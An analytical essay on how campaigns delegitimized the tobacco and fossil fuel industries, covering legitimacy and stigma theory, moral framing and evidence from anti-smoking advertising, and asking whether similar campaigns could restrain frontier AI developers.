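# Delegitimizing profitable industries: tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns as models for frontier AI

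## What it means to delegitimize an industry

To delegitimize an industry is to end the public's belief that it has a right to operate and to be heard. Health campaigners tried to do this to cigarette makers in the second half of the twentieth century, and climate campaigners have tried to do it to coal, oil and gas companies since about 2011. Both industries were legal and very profitable, and both had enough political influence to block or delay laws they disliked. The campaigners hoped that once an industry was disgraced, politicians would stop defending it and restrictions that had seemed impossible would become acceptable. Some opponents of advanced artificial intelligence now propose doing the same to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that develop them. Many of these opponents worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds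 the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks.

### The three industries

In the early 1950s, when cigarettes were a normal part of American life, medical researchers published studies linking smoking to lung cancer. The US Surgeon General issued an influential report on smoking in 1964, and a movement for nonsmokers' rights took hold around 1980. *Discursive Struggles and Contested Stigma Extensions* (Aranda, Vaara and colleagues, 2025), a study of newspaper coverage, reports that 33.2% of American adults smoked in 1980 and 15.1% in 2016. Cigarettes are still legal, but the companies that sell them have also lost political influence. They were once powerful across the country and are now vulnerable in all but a handful of states, according to *The Production of Stigma* (2015), a blog essay that treats tobacco as the closest model for a campaign against fossil fuels.

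Burning coal, oil and gas is the main cause of climate change. Around 2011, some climate activists shifted their focus from emissions to the companies that produce these fuels. Local groups affiliated with 350.org urged universities, churches and public funds to divest by selling their holdings in those companies or refusing to buy more. *The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism* (Ferns, Lambert and Günther, 2021), a study of the movement's language, describes divestment as a symbolic tool that activists promoted less to bankrupt the industry than to stigmatize it. More than 1,000 institutions had committed to divest by 2020. Other groups fought particular pipelines, coal mines and gas wells.

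The frontier AI industry is much younger than tobacco or oil. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also build large models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are some months behind the leaders. More than a billion people use AI. Revenue has grown very quickly, and OpenAI and Anthropic each take in billions of dollars a year, but both have made heavy losses because training and running the models costs so much. "Profitable" therefore describes tobacco and oil better than AI so far, since much of the money in AI comes from investors who expect profits later.

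### Legitimacy, stigma and denormalization

Most researchers who study organizations use the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within a society's norms, values and beliefs. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, leaves out "desirable" and keeps only "appropriate", to avoid confusing legitimacy with reputation or status. People may judge appropriateness by whether an organization obeys the law, serves their own interests or behaves morally, or they may be so used to it that they don't question it. These judgments can conflict; for example, someone may value a chatbot they rely on at work and still think its maker is reckless.

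Deephouse and colleagues distinguish four states of legitimacy: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. Shoppers who buy a food company's products without a thought treat the company as accepted. An inspector who has just examined its factory and passed it regards the company as proper. The company's legitimacy becomes debated when customers and officials question its methods after an outbreak of listeria. The company becomes illegitimate only if society at large concludes that it should reform radically or cease to exist. Delegitimization is movement towards that last state. It harms a company in practice because most people and firms will deal only with organizations they regard as legitimate. For example, many customers who happily buy a state lottery ticket would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds.

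Critics can attack an organization's performance or its purpose, a distinction that Deephouse and colleagues take from earlier work by Hirsch and Andrews. Someone who complains that a chatbot invents facts is criticizing performance, and a more accurate chatbot would resolve the complaint. The objection that nobody should build superintelligence is about purpose, and a more capable product would not resolve it and would probably make it more pressing.

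Stigma is a mark of disgrace that makes others avoid association with a person, company or activity. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote about it in 1963 as something that individuals bear, and later researchers extended the idea to organizations. They distinguish event stigma, which follows an event such as a bankruptcy and tends to pass, from core stigma, which attaches to what an organization does every day. An oil spill can bring event stigma on one company, while a belief that extracting oil is itself shameful would be core stigma. Aranda and colleagues trace the stigma of whole industries to core stigma, since all the firms share the practice that people condemn. Stigma also depends on the audience, according to Hudson, Patterson and Dong's *Organizational Stigma* (2025). A tobacco-growing county and a medical school, for example, may see a cigarette maker differently.

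Researchers dispute whether stigma is simply the opposite of legitimacy. *Let's Not "Taint" Stigma Research With Legitimacy, Please* (Helms, Patterson and Hudson, 2019) argues that an organization can be both stigmatized and legitimate. Hampel and Tracey's *Introducing a Spectrum of Moral Evaluation* objects to treating stigma as separate from other judgments and places it on the same scale as moral legitimacy. Tobacco seems to support the first view, since cigarette makers pay taxes and sell through ordinary shops despite their reputation. Hampel and Tracey could reply that they mean only moral legitimacy, which cigarette makers have little of. On either view, a campaign may disgrace an industry but leave its right to operate largely intact.

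Denormalization means making a once ordinary behaviour or business seem abnormal and unacceptable. In 1998, California's health department described the aim as creating a social and legal climate in which tobacco becomes less desirable, less acceptable and harder to get. In *If you smoke, you stink* (2013), the philosopher Kristin Voigt notes that "not normal" can mean either uncommon or improper. Denormalization uses both meanings by telling smokers that most people do not smoke and that nobody should. Some public health writers argue that making smoking look unglamorous is very different from stigmatizing anyone. Voigt doubts that the distinction is so clear, and cites a study in which smokers reported that smoking bans made them feel like lepers. Industry denormalization applies the same method to companies and their conduct rather than to their customers.

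### Dislike, regulation and prohibition

An industry can be unpopular without being illegitimate. Many people resent their bank or airline, but hardly any of them think banks and airlines have no right to exist. A poll in which most respondents distrust AI companies would therefore not show whether they want those companies to behave better or to stop existing.

Regulation can improve an industry's standing, since a company that has passed an inspection has an official answer to its critics. It can also mark a position between legitimacy and illegitimacy. In *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy*, Siraz, Claes and colleagues (2022) call it "conditional legitimacy" when people accept a business as long as it meets stated conditions. Their example is the Dutch campaign by animal welfare groups against *plofkippen*, or "exploding chickens", breeds that grow so fast that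 their health suffers. Many retailers stopped selling that meat although no law required it, while chicken in general remained acceptable. Under conditional illegitimacy, people condemn an activity in principle but tolerate it in special circumstances, as with whaling by certain Inuit communities. Siraz and colleagues add that a legitimate business can move from the first state to the second if it faces more and more conditions. Cigarettes may be close to that point. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites*, an analysis of Norwegian survey data, says that no other legal consumer product is regulated as strongly.

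Delegitimizing an industry is also different from prohibiting it. Street vendors often work outside the law, yet banks, suppliers and customers deal with them without objection. Governments have kept tobacco legal but worked to make it less acceptable, with bans on indoor smoking and pictures of disease on the packets. In the case of foie gras, which producers make by force-feeding ducks or geese, disapproval and prohibition went together. Israel and California banned its production after long debates about animal welfare. Because an industry's legal status and public standing can change separately, each needs its own evidence.

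### Four possible targets

Campaigners also have to decide whether they want people to condemn the people who use a product, the product itself, the company that sells it, or one of that company's activities. The table gives an example of each.

| Target | Tobacco | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A smoker in a bar | A frequent flyer | A student who writes essays with a chatbot |
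| Product | Cigarettes | Coal | General-purpose AI models |
| Company | Philip Morris | ExxonMobil | OpenAI |
| One activity | Advertising to children | Opening new coal mines | Trying to build superintelligence |

Tobacco campaigners have targeted smokers, the product, the companies and particular practices. A British health service advertisement showed a man approaching a woman in a bar, smelling smoke and making his excuses. It gave no medical information. Warnings on packets target the product by signalling that tobacco is unlike other things in the shop. The American "Truth" campaign targeted the companies, and one of its advertisements showed activists laying out body bags around a tobacco company's headquarters. Other efforts focused on practices such as marketing to children and lying to government officials. *Responding to Food Industry Initiatives to Be "Part of the Solution"*,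 a commentary on food companies, credits these efforts with a key part in bringing about more effective regulation.

According to *The Production of Stigma*, campaigns against smoking and smokers were integral to the disgrace of tobacco. If that is right, a movement that uses tobacco as a model but spares users is copying only part of what happened.

The divestment movement did avoid blaming people who use fossil fuels. 350.org argued that if wrecking the climate is wrong, then "it is wrong to profit from that wreckage", and so blamed companies and shareholders rather than motorists. This choice made sense because, as Ferns and colleagues point out, fossil fuels also brought widespread economic development and people use them every day. Activists therefore had to stigmatize an industry that others could just as well celebrate.

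AI campaigners have the same reason not to shame users, since doing so would insult more than a billion people, many of whom the campaign would need as supporters. If the campaign targeted the attempt to build superintelligence, someone could use a chatbot daily and support the campaign without hypocrisy. But that attempt is harder to separate from the rest of a company's business than advertising to children is. A cigarette maker can stop advertising to children and keep making the same cigarettes for adults. An AI company may use the same researchers, chips and training methods for its next commercial model as for its pursuit of superintelligence, and outsiders could struggle to tell the two apart.

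### The argument from analogy

The case for treating tobacco and fossil fuels as models for AI comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The campaigns against tobacco and fossil fuels lowered those industries' public standing.
2. Lower standing produced restrictions that the industries had until then been able to block.
3. Frontier AI is like tobacco and fossil fuels in the respects that made this work.
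4. So a similar campaign could restrain frontier AI.

Surveys repeated over many years could help show whether the campaigns lowered the industries' standing, especially surveys about the right to operate or take part in policymaking and not just about trust. Behaviour, such as politicians returning donations or universities refusing research money, is better evidence. Newspaper coverage can also show that an industry's standing fell. Aranda and colleagues collected 11,007 articles on smoking and tobacco published in five leading newspapers from 1980 to 2016, and found that stigma grew in stages but was never complete, because the industry contested it throughout. Coverage is weaker evidence of why standing fell, since journalists also respond to new medical findings and to scandals that campaigners had no part in. The claim that the campaigns lowered the industries' standing would be weaker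 if standing fell just as far in places without a campaign, or fell only among people who already disliked the industry.

It is harder to show that an industry's lower standing leads to new restrictions, because restrictions can also lower its standing. Voigt describes how strong norms against smoking may make it easier to raise cigarette taxes, but also how smoking bans make smoking less acceptable. So if the places with the strictest laws also have the most hostile public, either could have caused the other. Better evidence would be a case in which a bill fails, the industry's standing drops, and a similar bill then passes with the votes of legislators who cite the industry's conduct as their reason. Restrictions that passed while an industry was still in good standing would count against the premise, as would an industry that fell into disgrace and kept its political protection. So would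 a better explanation for the restrictions, such as a court case or a cheap substitute.

The tobacco and fossil fuel campaigns can serve as models for frontier AI if AI shares the features that made them work, even if chatbots and cigarettes look very different. Ferns and colleagues review research on analogy that separates surface similarity, such as a cat and a panther both being black, from structural similarity, where the relations between the parts match. Tobacco, oil and AI all involve large companies, heavy lobbying and talk of deadly risk, but these may be surface features. The structural features might instead be victims whom the public can see, proof that executives hid what they knew, or a government that is able to accept a smaller industry. The comparison could fail because AI is useful for a very wide range of purposes, governments value it for commercial and military reasons,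 and its developers may be able to move their work elsewhere.

The conclusion is modest in one way, since it is only that a campaign could restrain frontier AI. But "restrain" could mean a national law that slows three American companies or a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. A campaign might win the law but do little to bring about the halt, because it drove the work abroad. The conclusion could also be true even if the analogy fails. If a campaign against AI companies damaged their standing and a restriction they had long blocked then became law, that would be direct evidence for the conclusion, without any comparison to tobacco.

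## Moral frames that present an industry as reckless

Before campaigners can disgrace a legal business, they have to persuade people that someone is doing wrong. Sociologists use the word "frame" for the interpretation a movement offers. For example, people can blame lung cancer on smokers' weak will, which suggests that doctors should give firmer advice, or on what cigarette companies do, which suggests that governments should restrain the companies.

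*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides framing into three tasks. Activists name a wrong and a culprit (diagnosis), propose a remedy (prognosis) and give people a reason to act (motivation). The diagnosis tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable, and activists often disagree about it. In the 1980s, peace groups that all feared nuclear war disagreed over whether to blame the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology or one of the superpowers. In another study, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at their own government. Research reviewed by Polletta and Chen (2011) suggests that clear, focused and coherent frames win more support. Blaming an industry helps make a frame clear because companies have names, headquarters and executives.

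### Arms makers in the 1930s

In 1934 Helmuth Engelbrecht, a university instructor, and Frank Hanighen, a journalist, published *Merchants of Death*, a bestseller about the arms industry. They accused weapons companies of bribing officials and stirring up "war scares" so that governments would buy more weapons. Americans had a reason to act because they remembered their country's more than 53,000 battle deaths in the First World War and feared another war.

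Engelbrecht and Hanighen's argument was more cautious than their book's title. *Merchants of Death* (2021), a history of the campaign in The American Conservative, points out that they denied arms makers were the sole cause of American entry into the war. In an extract the Waipa Post published as *The Way Out* (1934), they also wrote that attempts to deal with arms makers in isolation were "almost certain to fail", because a world that expects war needs an arms industry.

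Pressed by peace activists led by Dorothy Detzer, the Senate created a committee in April 1934 to investigate the munitions industry, chaired by Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota. The committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*. The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) found that almost every company the committee investigated had at times won foreign orders through what amounted to bribery, and that some had worked against nearly every proposal to limit arms. An agent for American shipbuilders claimed credit for wrecking a naval disarmament conference in 1927. One salesman complained of a business "where a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living". But the committee did not find that arms makers alone had started any war.

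Nye wanted the government to take over the arms industry and suggested a wartime tax of 98% on high incomes, but neither happened. Early in 1936 he accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of withholding information from Congress before the war, and furious Democrats cut off the committee's funding. Nye had extended the blame from companies to a president the majority party revered, and lost allies the inquiry needed.

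The hearings led to no legal action against the companies, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Transfers and Trade*, but they did lead to the Munitions Control Board, the first federal agency to regulate the arms trade. They also helped pass the Neutrality Act of 1935, which required an embargo on arms sales to countries at war. Later acts banned loans to those countries and extended the rules to civil wars. The inquiry was only one cause of these laws. The National WWII Museum's *The Neutrality Acts of the 1930s* also stresses widespread shock at American losses in the First World War.

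Public hostility outlasted the committee. In a Gallup poll of January 1937, 82% of Americans favoured banning private companies from selling munitions. Some companies also changed their behaviour. The chemical company DuPont had already broken off talks with European gunpowder makers in 1934 because it feared being accused of fomenting wars, and General Motors later offered the government large price cuts to avoid a reputation for profiteering.

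Yet Congress had restricted which foreign customers the companies could supply, and left the industry in private hands. The frame had made people hate arms makers, but the government still needed them, and Congress loosened even those restrictions once Germany threatened the rest of Europe. In 1939 it allowed friendly countries to buy American weapons for cash, and in 1941 the Lend-Lease Act let the president lend or give weapons away.

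### Tobacco and fossil fuel companies

Public health campaigners borrowed their frame for tobacco from the study of infectious disease. Smoking kills on the scale of an epidemic, and campaigners described cigarette companies as the vector, or carrier, of lung cancer, just as mosquitoes are the vector of malaria. In this frame, smokers are victims, and a government that only lectures them is like one that tells malaria patients to be more careful. The remedy is to control the vector by restricting how companies design, advertise and sell cigarettes. Campaigners often justify these restrictions as a way to protect children, whom the companies need as future customers. The American "truth" advertisements also blamed the companies.

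The comparison understates the companies' responsibility in one respect, because a mosquito has no intentions. A World Health Organization inquiry made this point in 2000, observing that mosquitoes have no lobbyists. But the frame had an advantage over "merchants of death", because doctors had decades of evidence that cigarettes kill by the time campaigners called the companies a vector, whereas historians still argue about what causes wars.

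In "Global Warming's Terrifying New Math", a 2012 article in *Rolling Stone*, the writer and 350.org co-founder Bill McKibben made the best-known case that the fossil fuel industry is reckless. He wrote that governments had agreed to keep warming below 2°C, and that to have a reasonable chance of that, people could release only about 565 more gigatons of carbon dioxide by the middle of the century. But the coal, oil and gas reserves that companies and some countries already planned to burn would release about 2,795 gigatons, roughly five times as much.

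McKibben concluded that the industry could not carry out its ordinary business plan without wrecking the climate. He was criticizing the industry's purpose, since an oil company could meet every safety rule and still do what he objected to. He called the industry "Public Enemy Number One" and gave a strategic reason, that "movements require enemies". Appeals to individuals to change their habits had achieved little, partly because people like cheap flights and warm houses. McKibben proposed a price on carbon, and he hoped that divestment, modelled on the campaign against apartheid South Africa, would weaken the industry's power to block it.

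The arithmetic let the movement define the problem with unusual precision. It was less useful for identifying who was responsible, because much of the fuel belongs to countries such as Kuwait and Venezuela, which have no shareholders whom students could shame.

### AI developers as gamblers

Some opponents of frontier AI say that its developers are gambling with everyone's lives. They argue that a few companies are racing to build superintelligence despite knowing that it might kill everyone, and that nobody outside those companies has agreed to take that risk. They usually propose stopping the race through laws and international agreements, and they urge people to act so that they and their children survive.

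The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that moral disgust could slow the work more than formal rules would. Miller (2023), in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and violent misuse would set off public anger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) The anger would then cut off four things that developers need:

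- **Talent:** Researchers are used to prestige and have little practice at being despised. Many could move to well-paid work in games or cybersecurity.
- **Money:** Investors would avoid a tainted industry, and a large company that owned an AI laboratory might have to close or sell it to protect its share price.
- **Suppliers:** Chip makers, cloud providers, banks and law firms would fear disgrace by association.
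- **Law:** Politicians would find bans easier to pass, and prosecutors might apply existing laws against reckless endangerment.

Miller rejected violence as counterproductive and took no position in that essay on whether a backlash would be good. By 2025 he was openly calling for one. He argued that people judge other people as well as abstract risks, so if campaigners say a company is endangering every child on Earth but stay friendly with its staff, listeners will conclude that the campaigners don't mean it. He wanted people to ostracize AI workers, then offer a way back to those who left and blew the whistle.

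Miller's historical examples are the bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and the bans on human cloning after public revulsion in the 1990s. In both cases disgust and law reinforced each other, but few people used or wanted either technology, so governments gave up little by banning them.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, makes a milder request in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). He urges people to state their real fears plainly and without embarrassment. He argues that someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should not talk only about terrorists using chatbots to make bioweapons. He approves of saying, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Courage here means being frank about the danger, which Soares says is compatible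 with politeness.

Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction. One drafter thought the bill failed because it was already slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated industry, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual paperwork. He admits that the episode fits both explanations.

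Nate Soares offers more recent evidence from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This shows that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt message, but the sample is tiny and hand-picked. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

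### Replies to Miller

Several people who shared Miller's fears thought that stigma would backfire. One reply compared him to militant vegans. When a small minority calls ordinary people murderers, onlookers usually decide that the minority is behaving badly. But in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, social disapproval seems to deter meat-eating. On this view, a movement should win over the majority before it condemns anyone, and even then it should target chief executives rather than junior researchers.

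Miller answered that most people are already worried but do not know that they are the majority. In one survey, 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. Another participant added that the vegan comparison fails because most people eat meat but hardly anyone builds superintelligence. Both points are fair, but people can agree that a risk deserves priority without being willing to shun a neighbour who works at OpenAI. The discussion also gave the critics some support. An OpenAI safety researcher found someone's comparison to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann abhorrent and said that it did not make him want to talk to people who say such things.

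Stigma may also fail to reach its targets. It works best on people who can't avoid those who disapprove of them, but AI researchers' colleagues, friends and partners are often in the same field. The precedent from physics is discouraging, since many physicists shunned Edward Teller, but mainly for testifying against Robert Oppenheimer at a security hearing and much less for promoting the hydrogen bomb. If this is right, condemnation by respected AI scientists would hurt far more than condemnation by strangers.

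Other critics expect the near-term benefits of AI to outweigh any backlash, and say AI research is easier to do in private than nuclear or genetic research, which needs controlled materials or special laboratories. Miller replied that stigma has held back fields such as behaviour genetics and intelligence research by scaring off students and funders. But those fields depend on universities and public grants, so they resemble academic AI research more than AI companies, which can pay very high salaries out of revenue and investors' money.

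A backlash might also target the wrong systems. One commenter on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* noted that the likely triggers are misuses of narrow AI, while most of the danger lies in more general systems. Anger about fake pornography could lead to a law against it without slowing the race to superintelligence. In a reply headed *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, a reader who thought the strategy potentially sensible warned that if conservatives attack AI as a liberal project, liberals may start to defend it.

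### Evidence on AI-risk messages

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that much public anger at AI has no clear target. Protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, and vandals at a Montréal research institute wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Luccioni and LaCroix call this a moral panic that helps AI companies, since a product that could destroy civilization must be powerful and therefore valuable. They also say talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

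In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which worried participants more throughout. This is good evidence against the distraction argument, at least over the length of a survey. But the experiments tested descriptions of AI, so they don't show whether calling its developers reckless would turn anyone against the companies.

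Benford and Snow report that nuclear disarmament activists who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They kept going by talking about duty. AI campaigners are at least as exposed to this problem, since their message is that everyone may die soon and that some of the world's richest companies are responsible.

### Developers who say they are making AI safer

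The charge of recklessness is hardest to prove against a developer that agrees about the danger. Such a company says that others will build superintelligence anyway, and that it is better for careful people to be at the front, where they can study the risks and influence the rules. An Anthropic employee who replied to Miller believed that making models more capable lowered the risk of extinction overall, but saw about a 25% chance that his work was a horrible mistake.

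People with good intentions can still be reckless. Under the American Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would act. A driver who speeds through a town to get a dying passenger to hospital knows he is endangering pedestrians. Whether he is reckless depends on how fast he drives, how ill the passenger is and whether he could have called an ambulance.

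Applied to an AI company, the test has a part that is easy to meet, since leaders who warn about the danger in public cannot claim ignorance of it. Whether the risk is substantial remains in dispute, though a company that calls it substantial can hardly use that dispute as a defence. Most of the argument is therefore about justification. Campaigners would have to show at least one of the following:

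- The company speeds up its rivals by more than its safety work helps.
- It takes risks that it could avoid without falling behind, for example by cutting short its tests or dropping promises when they become expensive.
- It resists binding limits on all developers, although such limits would remove its reason for racing.

The last of these is the easiest for outsiders to check, because lobbying leaves more of a public record than research does. A company that says it would stop if everyone else did has a serious answer to the charge of recklessness if it works hard for a law that makes everyone stop, but not if it lobbies against that law.

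Each company may also be right about its rivals while the race as a whole is still reckless. Soares allows for a developer who thinks all AI companies should be shut down but builds superintelligence anyway, expecting to do it better than the next one. Shaming that developer into quitting would leave the others racing. If the race itself is what's wrong, the remedy is a rule for all of them, and disgracing individual companies is useful only to the extent that it helps bring about that rule.

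## Turning the public against tobacco companies rather than smokers

By the late 1980s, Americans had heard for more than twenty years that smoking kills, and millions still smoked. Some health campaigners decided to talk less about the health effects of smoking and more about how cigarette companies behaved. This strategy is called industry denormalization, and its supporters argue that it reduces smoking and makes strict tobacco laws easier to pass. There is fairly good evidence that campaigns built on it reduced smoking among teenagers. There is weaker evidence that attacking the industry caused the reduction, and little direct evidence that it made laws easier to pass.

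### The theory

The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Tobacco Industry Denormalization* (2004), a pamphlet by the Canadian group's director, Garfield Mahood, gives a campaigner's account of how the strategy should work. Mahood argued that cigarette makers had spent decades making themselves look like any other business. They sponsored sports and the arts, put executives on hospital boards and even paid for university courses in business ethics. Governments then hesitated to single out a legal industry that sold a legal product. Campaigners hoped to reverse this in four steps:

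1. They publicize what the companies did, preferably in the companies' own words.
2. The public stops blaming smokers for their weak will and blames the companies for recruiting them as teenagers.
3. Fewer young people start smoking and more smokers try to quit, because nobody likes being manipulated.
4. Voters and politicians stop seeing tobacco as an ordinary business, and accept laws that they would think unfair to other companies.

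Exposing tobacco companies' conduct turns the public against them only if the conduct is worse than people expect. In one survey, three-quarters of Russian adults thought that tobacco companies definitely or possibly bribed politicians, but only a minority thought the companies behaved unethically. Respondents saw bribery as typical of a Russian corporation.

Advertisements against the industry appeal to teenagers' pride. A teenager who smokes to defy adults may ignore a health warning because adults wrote it. An advertisement about executives planning how to hook teenagers makes smoking look like obeying those executives. Bruce Silverman, whose agency made California's advertisements in the mid-1990s, called debunking the industry "the bedrock on which the campaign rests".

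### Blaming companies and shaming smokers

Mahood wanted campaigners to use the word "denormalization" only for the industry and its products. He wrote that cigarette makers preferred to apply it to smoking because they could then accuse health groups of attacking their customers. Many health officials have tried to make smoking itself unacceptable. According to *The effect of school smoke-free policies on smoking stigmatization*, they often assume that smokers who feel stigma are more likely to quit.

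*Tobacco Denormalization and Industry Beliefs Among Smokers from Four Countries* (Hammond, Fong and colleagues, 2006) compared social pressure on smokers with hostility toward tobacco companies. The researchers surveyed 9,058 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia by telephone in late 2002, and reached about three-quarters of them again about eight months later. Smokers rated three statements about other people's disapproval of smoking and three about the tobacco industry. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated (0.16), so a smoker who felt judged did not necessarily resent the companies. Some smokers also distrusted the companies without holding them responsible. In Canada, 76% disagreed that tobacco companies can be trusted to tell the truth, but only 51% thought the companies should take responsibility for the harm smoking does.

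Smokers who felt the most disapproval had 2.6 times the odds of intending to quit compared with those who felt the least. Smokers who were most hostile to the industry had 1.9 times the odds compared with those who were least hostile. But of the two attitudes measured in the first survey, only disapproval predicted who had quit by the second. Smokers whose hostility to the industry grew between the surveys were also more likely to have quit, though they may have turned against the companies after quitting.

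Among these adults, feeling judged was at least as closely linked to quitting as anger at the industry was. The main objection to shaming smokers is ethical. Adult smoking in Scotland fell from 28% in 2003 to 21% in 2016, according to *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation*, but the remaining smokers are concentrated in the poorest areas, and people who were already marginalized bear most of the stigma. Some of them have tried to quit and failed, as *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites* points out. A defender of shaming could reply that poor smokers have the most to gain from quitting because they also suffer much of the disease, but those who can't quit miss out on that gain and bear the stigma as well as the disease.

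Blaming companies reduces the burden on smokers but doesn't remove it, because the advertisements usually run alongside smoking bans. *The profound effects of the denormalisation of smoking* (Hanley-Jones, Letcher and Wood, 2019) describes how such bans in Australia have moved smokers into alleys and car parks. The message about the industry may also reach some people more than others. Hammond and colleagues found that older and better-educated smokers were more hostile to the companies.

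### California's campaign

In 1988 California's voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a packet of cigarettes from January 1989. A fifth of the money went to anti-smoking advertisements and education. The state's advertisements kept to three messages: the tobacco industry lies, nicotine is addictive and second-hand smoke kills. Officials also promoted smoke-free places.

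Cigarette consumption fell quickly until about 2000 and more slowly afterwards. By 2014 Californians smoked 29.4 packets per adult per year, and consumption in the rest of the country was 90% higher. By one estimate, the state's programme cost the industry $9.2 billion in pre-tax sales, with a plausible range of $3.8 billion to $14.7 billion.

In *Tobacco Taxes and the Anti-Smoking Media Campaign*, Hu, Sung and Keeler used quarterly cigarette sales from 1980 to 1992 to compare the effects of the tax and the advertisements. They later published an estimate that the tax reduced sales by 819 million packets between the third quarter of 1990 and the end of 1992, and the advertisements by 232 million. The tax's estimated effect was about three and a half times that of all three advertising messages combined.

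The state's lead over the rest of the country has a similar explanation. Researchers who modelled consumption in every state found that each extra dollar of tax was associated with 4.8 fewer packets per adult per year, and that consumption also fell as more smokers kept their homes smoke-free. Advertisements may well have persuaded some smokers to smoke outside, but if so, the message about second-hand smoke probably did more to persuade them than the one about lying companies.

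### Florida and the national truth campaign

In April 1998 Florida launched the "truth" campaign, with television advertisements that showed teenagers confronting the tobacco industry. Two years later, young people in Florida were less likely than those elsewhere in the country to have smoked in the past month, and they thought worse of cigarette companies. Those who believed the companies lie and try to recruit the young were less likely to smoke.

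Florida then stopped the campaign, which allowed a rough test of its effect. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared six telephone surveys from the campaign years with surveys of about 1,800 young people in 2004 and 2006. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or over. The rise is consistent with the campaign having held smoking down, but it came several years after the campaign ended and may have had other causes.

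In February 2000, the American Legacy Foundation launched a national version of the truth campaign with money from the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the states. The campaign marketed its message as a brand, much as Nike markets shoes, and aimed it at the 12- to 17-year-olds most likely to smoke. Its best-known advertisement used 1,200 body bags, one for each American tobacco killed that day.

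Matthew Farrelly and colleagues published the most widely cited evaluation of the truth campaign in 2005. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates social programmes, the researchers used annual surveys of about 50,000 students from 1997 to 2002 and matched each school to one of 210 television markets. For each market they added up how much truth advertising had reached teenagers by the time of each survey. They tested whether smoking fell further where teenagers had seen more of the advertising, after allowing for family background, local incomes, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control.

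The share of students who had smoked in the past month fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18.0%. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that without the "truth" campaign it would have fallen only to 19.6%. By that estimate, the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall, and other causes for the rest. This amounts to roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers, a large effect for a series of advertisements.

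In 2009 Farrelly and colleagues published a study based on annual interviews with 8,904 young people, beginning in 1997. Those who lived where truth advertised more heavily were less likely to try a first cigarette, and the researchers estimated that the campaign had led to about 456,000 fewer smokers by 2004. The effect may not last into adulthood. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, which used data from 2002 to 2017, found no evidence that students exposed to truth or state campaigns in their last year of school were less likely to start smoking by age 19 or 20.

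### Separating the message from everything else

Smoking was becoming more expensive, less convenient and less visible during the same years, so any study of the truth campaign has to separate its effect from those changes. Comparing television markets with heavy and light exposure to the campaign helps account for nationwide changes, such as a limit on cigarette advertising, because they affected both groups. Prices differed between states, but Farrelly and colleagues controlled for them. Local smoke-free laws are a bigger problem, since they are not among the controls that CrimeSolutions lists. If places with heavy truth advertising also banned indoor smoking sooner, the campaign's estimated effect would include some of the bans' effect. CrimeSolutions raises the same concern about school programmes and local limits on sales to minors, and advises caution.

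The truth advertisements covered addiction, disease and the ingredients of cigarettes as well as blaming the industry, so even a perfect estimate of the campaign's effect would not show how much came from the blame. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* compares teenagers at high risk of smoking who remembered truth well with those who remembered little of it. The first group had 29% higher odds of thinking that cigarette companies try to get young people to start smoking, and 2.6 times the odds of thinking that a packet a day is harmful. This suggests that truth taught teenagers more about health than about companies, although teenagers who already disliked smoking may have remembered the advertisements better.

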